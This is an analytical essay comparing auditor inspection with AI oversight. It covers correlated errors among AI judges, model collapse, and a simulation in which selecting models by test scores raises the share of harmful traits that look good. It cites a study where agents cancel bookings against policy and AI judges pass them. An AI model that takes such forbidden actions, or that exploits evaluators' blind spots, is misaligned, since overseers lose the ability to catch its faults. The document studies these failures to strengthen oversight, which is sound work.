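A small pool can also make it harder to remove a bad member. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, and prosecutors agreed to a $456 million settlement instead of putting the firm on trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors were partly afraid of leaving only three large audit firms. If that is right, selection among auditors weakens as their number falls because each remaining firm is harder to do without, rather than because of drift, as in genetics.

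### Concentration and audit quality

By 2002 the Big Four audited 78 percent of US public companies, or 99 percent measured by sales, according to Accounting Today's *An Uncertain, and Scary Future*. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, urged regulators to monitor how this concentration affected price and quality.

The GAO returned to the subject in 2008. In its survey, quoted by the research blog beSpacific, 82 percent of large companies felt they had a choice of three auditors or fewer, and about 60 percent thought there was too little competition. But the journalist Arvind Hickman reported that the GAO found no harmful effect on audit fees, and its *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) concluded that the concentration did not call for immediate action. However, fees are a poor guide to how many errors auditors miss, because a careless audit can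 be cheap.

Research on audit quality suggests that the number of firms matters less than how they divide the market. In 2013 Jere Francis, Paul Michas and Scott Seavey compared 42 countries and found that audited earnings were more reliable where the Big Four together held a larger share of the market, but less reliable where one or two of the four dominated the others.

The official register makes the pool of auditors look larger than it is. According to CAalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026), 863 of the 1,444 firms registered with the PCAOB, the US inspector of auditors, had no part in auditing public companies or brokers. Most of the rest could not audit a multinational bank.

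### The outside inspector

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, in response to Enron and similar scandals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, oversees the PCAOB. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers and interview the audit team.

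Their most serious finding is a "Part I.A deficiency", which means the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes an audit in which the firm tested no controls over the prices a client used to record some of its revenue, and checked too small a sample of that revenue.

The table gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency. The 2023 figures come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), and the later ones from Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026).

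| Firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 public clients | 53% | 52% | 18% |

Rates had risen before they fell. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports Big Four rates of 12 percent in 2020, 16 percent in 2021 and 26 percent in 2022. EY's rate varied more. Inspectors faulted 12 of its 56 audits in 2021 and 25 of 54 in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB dings EY, other big firms in new inspections*. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) reports later counts of 22 of 59, 18 of 64 and finally 3 of 64.

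There were four big firms in each of these years, so the number of firms can't explain the rise or the fall. A pool in meltdown also doesn't recover while its size stays the same. The PCAOB's staff linked the rise to the pandemic and credited the improvement in 2024 partly to more in-person work, better training for junior staff and closer supervision. That would make sense if auditing is partly a craft that people learn by watching each other, as in Henrich's model, but the staff were reporting impressions they had not tested.

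### Why the rates are not error rates

Inspectors deliberately look for audits that are likely to have problems. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), they chose 48 of the 64 audits they inspected because these seemed risky, and 12 at random. A special team chose the other four to study particular topics. The PCAOB warns that such a selection does not represent all of a firm's audits, and that the mix changes from year to year.

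Inspectors choose risky audits, which makes the rate too high, but they examine only part of each audit, which makes it too low. Neither a deficiency nor a clean inspection shows whether the accounts were right. Of the 256 companies whose audits the inspectors reviewed in 2025, the four firms' reports mention only one that restated its accounts. It was a PwC client, and PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) describes the restatement as unrelated to the inspection.

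The reports do record how inspectors chose the deficient audits. Adding up the Big Four's figures gives a rough idea of how much the selection matters:

| Inspection year | Deficient among audits chosen for risk | Deficient among all others |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| 2024 | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |
| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

The last column is closer to what a typical audit would show, though it includes audits the special team chose as well as those chosen at random. It also rests on very few cases, and one deficiency in 64 is compatible with a true rate as high as 8 percent.

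Repeat inspection of this kind could measure the errors that AI evaluators miss. A second team would re-examine a random sample of finished evaluations and count the faults the first team missed. To show whether a smaller pool misses more, the second team would have to sample randomly every year and keep its methods the same. The count would still leave out faults that both teams missed, unless someone could estimate their number from separate inspections of the same work. The second team should therefore have a different background from the first. The PCAOB falls somewhat short of this, since its current chair and his chief of staff both used to work for EY.

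### Better audits or a gentler inspector?

A falling deficiency rate can mean that auditors have improved or that inspectors report less. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, suspects that reduced reporting explains much of the fall in 2025. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that chance alone would produce such a large improvement at the Big Four about once in 14,000 times. Had earlier trends continued, he would have expected a rate of 14 to 17 percent, but the actual rate was 8 percent.

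Kramer also finds the reports' dates suspicious. The previous year's reports on the Big Four all carried the same date, but the latest are dated from 21 May to 22 July 2026, and EY's came last. Firms may challenge a draft report, and he thinks the board may have removed findings after a challenge. He concedes that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process confidential.

The timing of two announcements counts against him. Bloomberg Government's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reports that the PCAOB's acting chair said in September 2025 that early results showed fewer flaws. Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025) reports that EY predicted a flaw rate below 10 percent a week later. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026, so most of EY's improvement seems to have been visible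 before his board could edit anything.

Inspectors might still have become more lenient during 2025, when their agency was already under political pressure. But general leniency should have lowered the rate of faults everywhere, and the rate for foreign firms in the global networks rose from 24 to 26 percent. EY credits several years of investment in technology, among other changes, according to CFO Dive. Much of the improvement is probably real, though the 8 percent rate may make the firms look better than they are.

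The inspector's position has weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut the board's budget and required it to cut staff substantially, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. In 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits before its previous chair left in July and only five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

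Logothetis wants inspectors to use the firms' internal assessments when deciding which audits and topics to examine. He told an advisory group that this might allow more inspections, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). But inspectors could then miss the same risks as the firms, because a firm would leave out of its assessment any risk it had failed to recognise. Random selection avoids this problem, so the 12 random audits per firm would become more valuable.

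### Fewer new accountants

The supply of recruits has been shrinking. US colleges awarded about 65,000 bachelor's and master's degrees in accounting in 2021–22 and about 55,000 in 2023–24, according to the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body. The supply may be recovering, since the National Student Clearinghouse counted about 12 percent more accounting undergraduates in spring 2025 than a year earlier.

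People in the profession usually blame the shortage on long hours, better starting pay in finance and technology, and the extra year of study that most states long required for a licence. They don't often cite shame over bad audits, so the shortage doesn't look like part of a meltdown.

Smaller graduating classes could still lead to more errors if fewer people have to do the same work, but deficiency rates fell in 2024 and 2025 while classes were shrinking. The effect might take longer to appear, because fewer graduates this year means fewer senior auditors in ten years. There could also be a feedback loop in which bad inspection results create extra work, tired staff leave because of it, and those who remain make more errors. Firms could check this by comparing resignation rates at offices with good and bad results.

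### What removes bad auditing

Auditors face other pressures besides inspection. Investors can sue them, and clients can leave a firm whose reputation suffers. Both pressures existed before 2002 but did not prevent the Enron scandal, even though Andersen had recently paid to settle claims over its audits of Waste Management and Sunbeam.

Better evidence for inspection comes from foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, because some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect them. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported weaknesses in a client's financial controls. All these auditors worked for companies with US investors, so liability and reputation are unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, countries that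 refuse inspectors may differ in other ways.

Inspection also seems to have improved the pool by making it smaller. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors had stopped auditing public companies after the 2002 reforms, and that those that left had done worse work than the firms that took over their clients. The shrinking was itself a form of selection, because the weakest auditors were the most likely to leave, whereas in a meltdown shrinking weakens selection.

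Reputation can discipline auditors without much help from the courts. Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan studied ChuoAoyama, a large Japanese auditor involved in an accounting fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. Investors in Japan rarely sued auditors, yet about a quarter of the firm's clients left as doubts about its work grew. But the clients could react only because the fraud had become public. Errors can damage an auditor's reputation only once people know about them, and inspections reveal some of them without waiting for a bankruptcy.

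Publishing the results by firm may therefore matter as much as the inspection. The PCAOB also inspects audits of brokerage firms, but its temporary programme for them does not publish a report on each auditor. Inspectors faulted 66 percent of those audits in 2025 and more than 75 percent in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Many brokerage auditors are small firms, so the comparison is only rough. Logothetis hopes to have a permanent programme running by early 2027. If it names the auditors, changes in their results could help separate the effect of publicity from that of inspection.

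## AI models that judge other AI models

To have an AI judge grade another model's work, someone writes a prompt containing the task, one or more answers and usually some grading instructions. The judge returns a verdict, such as a pass, a score or a choice between two answers. Developers use these verdicts to compare models and to train new ones. An extra verdict costs very little, so a developer who does not trust a single judge can use nine and take the majority verdict.

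How much a majority vote among nine AI judges helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least five err on the same case, which happens about 2 percent of the time. If the judges are identical, they are all wrong in 20 percent of cases, and the vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

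### Counting independent judges

Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. A formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of evaluators:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely, and 1 if they always err on the same cases. The formula comes from the variance of a panel's average error rate, which measures how much the rate varies by chance. If the judges are independent, this variance is proportional to 1/*n*. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The formula gives the size of the smaller, independent panel that would have the same variance.

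| Correlation *r* | Nine judges | A hundred judges | Upper limit (1/*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The effective number alone doesn't determine how often a majority vote fails. Suppose nine judges with 80 percent accuracy act as a single judge on 60 percent of cases and independently on the rest. Then *r* is 0.6 and the majority is wrong about 13 percent of the time, but another pattern of shared mistakes with the same *r* could give a different error rate. The effective number can even rise while the majority becomes less accurate. This happened when Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, altered some reference answers to imitate a panel in which one group of judges shares a bias. The effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

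In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured *r* for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 examples, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality should have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

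Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so an "error" may be a reasonable reading that most people didn't share. But on the examples where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.7. Kohli simulated panels of ten people from the human labels, and these had effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8.

Forecasting shows a similar gap between models and people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1.

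AI judges are likely to make similar errors because their developers train them on much of the same text, refine them with similar methods and give them similar grading prompts. The judges also share biases. In one of Kohli's tests, all nine judges tended to favour whichever answer came first, although the prompt was meant to prevent this.

### Do better models share more mistakes?

The best-known work on this problem is by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They needed a measure of similarity that would not simply reflect accuracy, since two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions even if they have nothing in common. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

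similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right on 80 percent of a set of four-option questions and their answers are independent, both will choose the right answer 64 percent of the time and the same wrong answer about 1 percent of the time, for an expected agreement of 65 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, their CAPA similarity is about 0.42, where 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. Unlike older measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice.

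Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51 percent. Accuracy explains part of this pattern, because accurate judges resemble accurate models, which earn higher marks. Even after adjusting for accuracy, the researchers found a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 between similarity and marks for every judge. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore does not ensure that it is neutral.

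They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same relationship in other data. Neither result establishes that capability itself causes the similarity.

Tests on newer models mostly agree. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of five weaker open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) had a correlation of only 0.20. On a second dataset, about safety, the errors of the same three leading models were again highly correlated, but those of three Gemini models were hardly more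 correlated than those of the weaker models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested still favoured answers from their own family. *Three Ceilings* (2026) reports that Pombal and colleagues found that using several judges reduces this kind of bias but doesn't remove it.

### Shared weaknesses or hard questions?

CAPA adjusts for each model's accuracy but not for the difficulty of each question. Suppose two independent models each get 95 percent of easy questions and 45 percent of hard ones right, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Each model has an overall accuracy of 70 percent. Based on that figure alone, we would expect both to be wrong on 9 percent of questions. Instead, both are wrong on 15 percent, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.3, even though the models share no particular weakness.

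*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed two large collections of test results with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. This seriously challenges the earlier findings. Garg had also co-written *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

But the correction can remove too much. It has to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that they all share looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI models, the models seemed uncorrelated, but their similarity reappeared as the researchers added models from other developers. The same thing happened with 40 versions of a single simple prediction method, which were bound to be alike. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible model of difficulty and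 ability can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that one of their two collections contains some shared structure, because models from the same developers cluster together, and that the other is inconclusive.

A better approach is to measure difficulty without using the judges being compared. Kohli used disagreement among people, which accounted for at most about a third of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Hossain and colleagues used the errors of weaker models and found that the correlation among six leading models stayed at 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. These results don't settle the dispute, because strong models may not find the same questions hard as people or weak models do, but they make difficulty alone an unlikely explanation. Faulty reference answers would also make good judges seem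 to err together, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that such answers were not the main cause in a test of rough numerical estimates.

For someone relying on a panel, the raw correlation between judges' errors matters more than its cause. If all nine judges miss a flaw, the panel misses it, whether the judges share a bias or the flaw is hard to see. The cause does affect the remedy, because adding judges with different training could offset a shared bias, while a flaw that is hard for every judge to see calls for a more capable judge or a different kind of test.

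### Adding different judges

Small changes to a judge do little to raise the effective number. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the options and added randomness to the answers, and the effective number stayed near 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. When Hossain and colleagues trained a second copy of a judge from a different random starting point, the copy added only about 0.1.

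Mixing model families helps more in some studies. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. Its 21 judges were worth only 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel was more accurate than any single member. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, while the best model alone was right 90 percent of the time. For 98 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Weaker judges that make the same mistakes can easily outvote the best one. A developer who wants to rely on the best judge instead needs some trustworthy answers to identify it.

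The most effective mixture that Hossain and colleagues tried combined strong and weak models. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five open-weight models raised this to 3.8. Accuracy rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, and the best three models reached 93.3 percent. On the safety dataset, however, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested.

It may be possible to find suitable judges without an answer key. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and compared them using a compression program. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the space saved indicates how similar two models' writing is. On ten unrelated tests, the pairs with the most different writing patterns had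 about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in meaning alone did not predict this agreement. After allowing for accuracy and meaning, the relationship between writing patterns and agreement was consistent but weak (a correlation of about −0.2), so it might help someone choose between candidate judges but could not guarantee that their errors were independent.

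AI judges with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared one type of judge, called a decision model, with three ordinary language models. On a set of medical conversations, the language models repeated 56 percent of the decision model's wrong verdicts, compared with 28 percent expected by chance.

### Checks that don't read the conversation

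A mechanical check can use entirely different evidence. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran AI agents through 2,160 simulated customer service episodes for an airline and a shop. In one episode, a customer asks to cancel a booking that the airline's policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the AI judge passes the episode.

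Im scored every episode in four ways. The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database with an answer key. An AI judge read the conversation, and a second judge also received the company's policy. The fourth method, a simple rule, compared whether the task required a database change with whether one had occurred. The AI judge gave the same verdict twice on 98 percent of episodes but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56 percent. Asking it again would therefore have added almost no new information.

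To find out which evaluator was right, two people labelled 120 of the episodes. Im also tried stronger judges on these.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the task correctly | Wrong decisions about database changes caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 82% | 40 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 77% | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 60% | 6–9 | 1 |
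| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 74% | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge with the policy | 58% | 51 | 40 |

The smaller judge passed at least 10 of the 11 episodes in which an agent made a forbidden change, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed six when it didn't have the policy. The rule caught all 11, but it could not have missed any, because it flags every change the task didn't call for, and Im defined the 11 cases as changes of that kind that the annotators also judged wrong.

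In the wider comparison, which is more useful, the rule missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions, mostly because the agent made a change when one was needed but got its content or timing wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol caught more of the 53 but also failed more good episodes. A judge and a rule that fail for different reasons might work well in combination, though Im didn't test them together. Someone must also specify in advance which requests should lead to a change, so the rule depends on part of an answer key.

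### People who check with a model

Human reviewers could add independence to a panel of AI judges, unless they rely on a model themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult two-option questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The participants answered alone, questioned an AI model and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its original answers were correct on three of each person's four questions.

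Accuracy rose from about 55 percent to 71 percent, but accepting the model's original answers would have given 75 percent. Each participant faced one question that the model had answered incorrectly, and 72 of the 192 participants got it right. On the other three questions, which the model had answered correctly, participants were wrong about 18 percent of the time. They corrected some of the model's errors but introduced more of their own. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had changed its answer during the conversation, so the participant didn't need to catch the error.

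Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but their overall improvement was not significantly greater. In a second experiment, people who checked GPT-4's answers by searching online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

These were older models and people without specialist knowledge, so the figures may not apply to professional evaluators. But Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that people probably helped because they knew some facts the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve. An organisation that wants an independent human opinion should at least record that opinion before the reviewer sees the AI judge's verdict.

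### Why shared error is not drift

Genetic drift takes generations to spread a harmful variant through a whole population, but two judges built from similar data make correlated errors from the start. Kohli measured these errors at a single point in time. Drift is also weaker in a larger population, while adding similar judges does little to reduce the effect of the errors they share. An asexual population descended from one founder is a closer biological comparison, because its members are alike from the beginning.

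The trend that Goel and colleagues found could make judges more alike over time. Similar training data would be enough to cause this, even if the pool didn't shrink and no judge inherited another's mistakes. Models can inherit mistakes when developers train them on the output of older models.

Shared error also weakens one link in a meltdown, because losing a judge from a highly correlated panel makes little difference. Cutting Kohli's panel from nine judges to five would lower its effective number of judges only from about 2.2 to 2.0, and removing any one of six particular judges made the panel more accurate. Losing a judge matters more if it errs differently from the rest. Dropping the five lowest-scoring members of Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel would halve its effective number, though accuracy on the main test would fall by only 1.5 points.

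## AI models trained on earlier models' output or on evaluators' verdicts

Developers often train new AI models on text that older models wrote. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) cites cases in which such text made up more than 98 percent of the data used to align a model. An AI judge can also learn from an older judge's verdicts, inheriting the older judge's mistakes along with its skill. This is much closer to biological inheritance than when several judges make similar mistakes because their developers used similar data.

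### Model collapse

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models get worse when each generation learns only from the previous one's output, a process called model collapse. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* explains that rare examples are less likely to appear in generated data, so each generation learns from a narrower range of material. Errors also build up in the data.

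The mechanism is easiest to follow when the "model" is just a bell curve, described by its average and its variance (a measure of spread). Suppose a developer fits the curve to *n* real measurements, draws *n* new numbers from it, fits a second curve to those numbers, and so on. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve under which the data would have been most probable. It measures spread around the sample's own average, which fits the sample more closely than the true average does. The estimated variance therefore comes out too low, by a fraction 1/*n* on average, and the shortfall compounds:

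expected variance after *t* rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

With *n* = 100, about 37 percent of the variance remains after 100 rounds. With *n* = 1,000, about 90 percent remains.

Geneticists use the same formula for drift. In a population of *N* individuals with one copy of each gene, and without selection or mutation, the chance that two randomly drawn copies differ falls by a fraction 1/*N* per generation. Here, the training examples correspond to the population, and they reproduce through the model. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) drew this parallel, and Gilestro later tested it on trained networks.

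Correcting the bias in the variance estimate does not prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) uses an unbiased estimator, so the expected variance never changes, but each run still collapses eventually. With *n* = 100, a typical run loses nearly two-thirds of its variance in 100 rounds, while a few runs with unusually high variance keep the average at its starting value. Under plain maximum likelihood, a typical run keeps only about 13 percent of its variance, compared with an average of 37 percent.

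Suresh and colleagues also calculate how long a word survives when each generation of models learns word frequencies from the previous generation's text. A word that appeared 100 times in the original text has at least a 63 percent chance of surviving 100 generations. For a word that appeared once, the chance is between 1 and 3 percent. They conclude that collapse could be very slow in practice, because real training sets are enormous.

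Real networks copy less faithfully than this. Gilestro trained an image generator on 30 kinds of handwritten digit, then trained each new copy only on the previous copy's images. Within 15 generations, it produced only one kind. This network exaggerated whatever was already common, so it collapsed faster than it would have through drift alone. Two other types of network spread probability onto things absent from their training data and collapsed more slowly. The loss can be permanent, as with Muller's ratchet. In Gilestro's simulations, a population never recovered what it had lost once its own collapsed output became its new standard.

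### Why keeping the original data helps

All these experiments discard the old data after each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared this with adding each generation's output to a growing pool that still contained the original data. Models of various sizes and designs moved towards collapse when the data was replaced, but not when it accumulated.

In the bell curve example, if the developer keeps every earlier batch and fits each new curve to the whole pool, the batch added in round *t* makes up only 1/*t* of the data. Its sampling error therefore has much less influence, and the expected fraction of variance lost in that round is 1/(*nt*²) instead of 1/*n*. These losses shrink so quickly that their total stays small. With *n* = 100, about 98 percent of the variance remains after 100 rounds or any larger number, compared with 37 percent after 100 rounds when the developer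 replaces the data.

Training on an ever-growing pool takes more compute with each generation. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of combining real and generated data. One compromise is to train each generation on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated pool, which leads to a gradual decline, according to *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026).

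Another option is to add a few fresh real examples every generation. Gilestro treats these as immigrants and derives the level at which diversity settles. If *m* is the number of real examples per generation, and generated examples greatly outnumber them, then:

share of the original diversity kept ≈ 2*m* / (2*m* + 1)

One real example per generation keeps about two-thirds of the diversity, and ten keep about 95 percent, whether the rest of the training set contains two hundred examples or two million. Conservation geneticists use a similar rule of thumb that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population connected to a larger one.

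The formula describes overall diversity, but evaluators often need to catch rare failures. If a failure appears in one real example out of 10,000, a developer would have to add about 10,000 random real examples per generation to have a 63 percent chance of including it. An AI judge retrained on its predecessor's verdicts plus a few hundred new human ones might therefore keep its overall diversity but lose the ability to recognize an unusual kind of sabotage. Choosing the real examples deliberately helps a great deal. When Gilestro divided a simulated body of knowledge into ten topics and drew all the real data from one of them, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7 percent when the same amount of real data was spread across all ten.

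Later work mostly suggests that collapse is avoidable. *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that some predictions of collapse depend on conditions unlike those of real training, and that developers can readily avoid several of the best-known scenarios. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (ICLR 2026) finds that repeated retraining on generated data does not cause collapse if an outside verifier, a person or a better model, checks the data.

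The verifier needs information that the models lack. Gilestro simulated 60 agents over 80 generations. In one version, agents earned their scores only by agreeing with the rest, and they settled on a confident but wrong consensus. Gilestro acknowledges that this follows from the rule, since a population rewarded for agreement will end up agreeing. But developers would apply much the same rule if they trained new AI judges to match the majority vote of existing ones.

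Developers can also combine models by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Gilestro compares this to sexual reproduction, which has similar benefits and risks. A merger of three small language models with different specialities scored 65 percent across all their tasks, while the best of the three scored 59 percent. But when separate lines of models had to merge in each of six generations, their accuracy fell to 27 percent, compared with 80 percent for lines that never merged. Mergers went worst when the parents had learned conflicting ways to answer the same kind of question, such as "yes/no" and "1/2", though these conflicts did not explain when the collapse began. Two AI judges with incompatible marking schemes might therefore combine badly even if each worked well alone.

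Model collapse involves inheritance and drift, but it is not a mutational meltdown. A damaged model can generate as many training examples as a healthy one, and the developer decides how many to use. The errors therefore don't reduce *n*, so the drift doesn't speed up as it does in a shrinking population.

### Eicher's simulation of alignment tests

Drift happens regardless of which examples are good. A developer who uses test results to decide which models to build on adds selection, and Eicher simulated how that selection affects harmful traits that a test can't detect.

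Each simulated model holds 50 "beliefs" from a stock of 3,000. A belief has a true value, which is positive if it does good in the world, and a test signal, which is positive if it makes the model look well aligned. A deceptive belief is harmful but looks good. The correlation between value and signal, ρ, represents how well the test measures what matters. In the simplest version, value and signal both follow bell curves centred on zero, and the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is:

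starting share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / (2π)

The share of beliefs that are harmful but look good falls from a quarter at ρ = 0, where the test carries no information about value, to zero at ρ = 1.

*Evolution of Alignment and Values*, an earlier draft on Eicher's website, describes a population of 300 models that evolves for 100 generations. Each model takes a fixed test, and its score is the average signal of the beliefs that the questions activate. Models with higher scores leave more copies. At the draft's usual setting, a model that scores 0.1 points higher than another leaves about 1.65 times as many copies on average.

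| Correlation ρ | Deceptive beliefs at the start | Deceptive beliefs at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 19–21% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The range for ρ = 0.5 covers different strengths of selection.

In the top row, value and signal are unrelated, so selection on the signal leaves about half of all beliefs harmful. The average true value stayed close to zero, which means the models did not become more harmful, but about 70 percent of the harmful beliefs now looked good on the test, compared with half at the start. At ρ = 0.5, the average true value and the deceptive share both rose. A fairly good test can therefore improve the models while making the remaining harm harder to see.

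Eicher also tried a version with three clusters of beliefs, one of them deceptive, and describes the result as troubling. When the deceptive cluster made up 10 percent of beliefs at the start, about 32 percent of beliefs were deceptive at the end. But the 10 percent counts only the deceptive cluster, while the 32 percent counts every belief that is harmful and looks good, including many in the other two clusters. Based on the spreads given in the draft, about 30 percent of all beliefs already fit that description before any selection. The increase was therefore only about two points, well within the variation between runs.

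In the most elaborate version, Eicher also changed the tests and the evaluators. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs, with no other change, lowered the models' average true value. Making the evaluator better at recognising value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 points but also lowered test scores, which Eicher considers economically unattractive. The best results came from combining both measures with mutation, which occasionally replaced one of a model's beliefs with a random one from the stock. This combination cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, with almost no change in test scores. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are necessary.

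These "beliefs" differ greatly from anything in a real model. They are separate items with fixed effects, and a model's true value is their sum. Training a real model changes many behaviours at once, and whether a behaviour is harmful depends on the situation. Eicher also improves the evaluator by raising ρ directly, so the simulation can show the benefit of a better evaluator but not how to get one.

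### Training against a reviewer

Eicher's mutations are random, like those in DNA. The chance of a copying error in a gene doesn't depend on whether selection would remove it. Training is different because developers adjust a model specifically to earn better verdicts.

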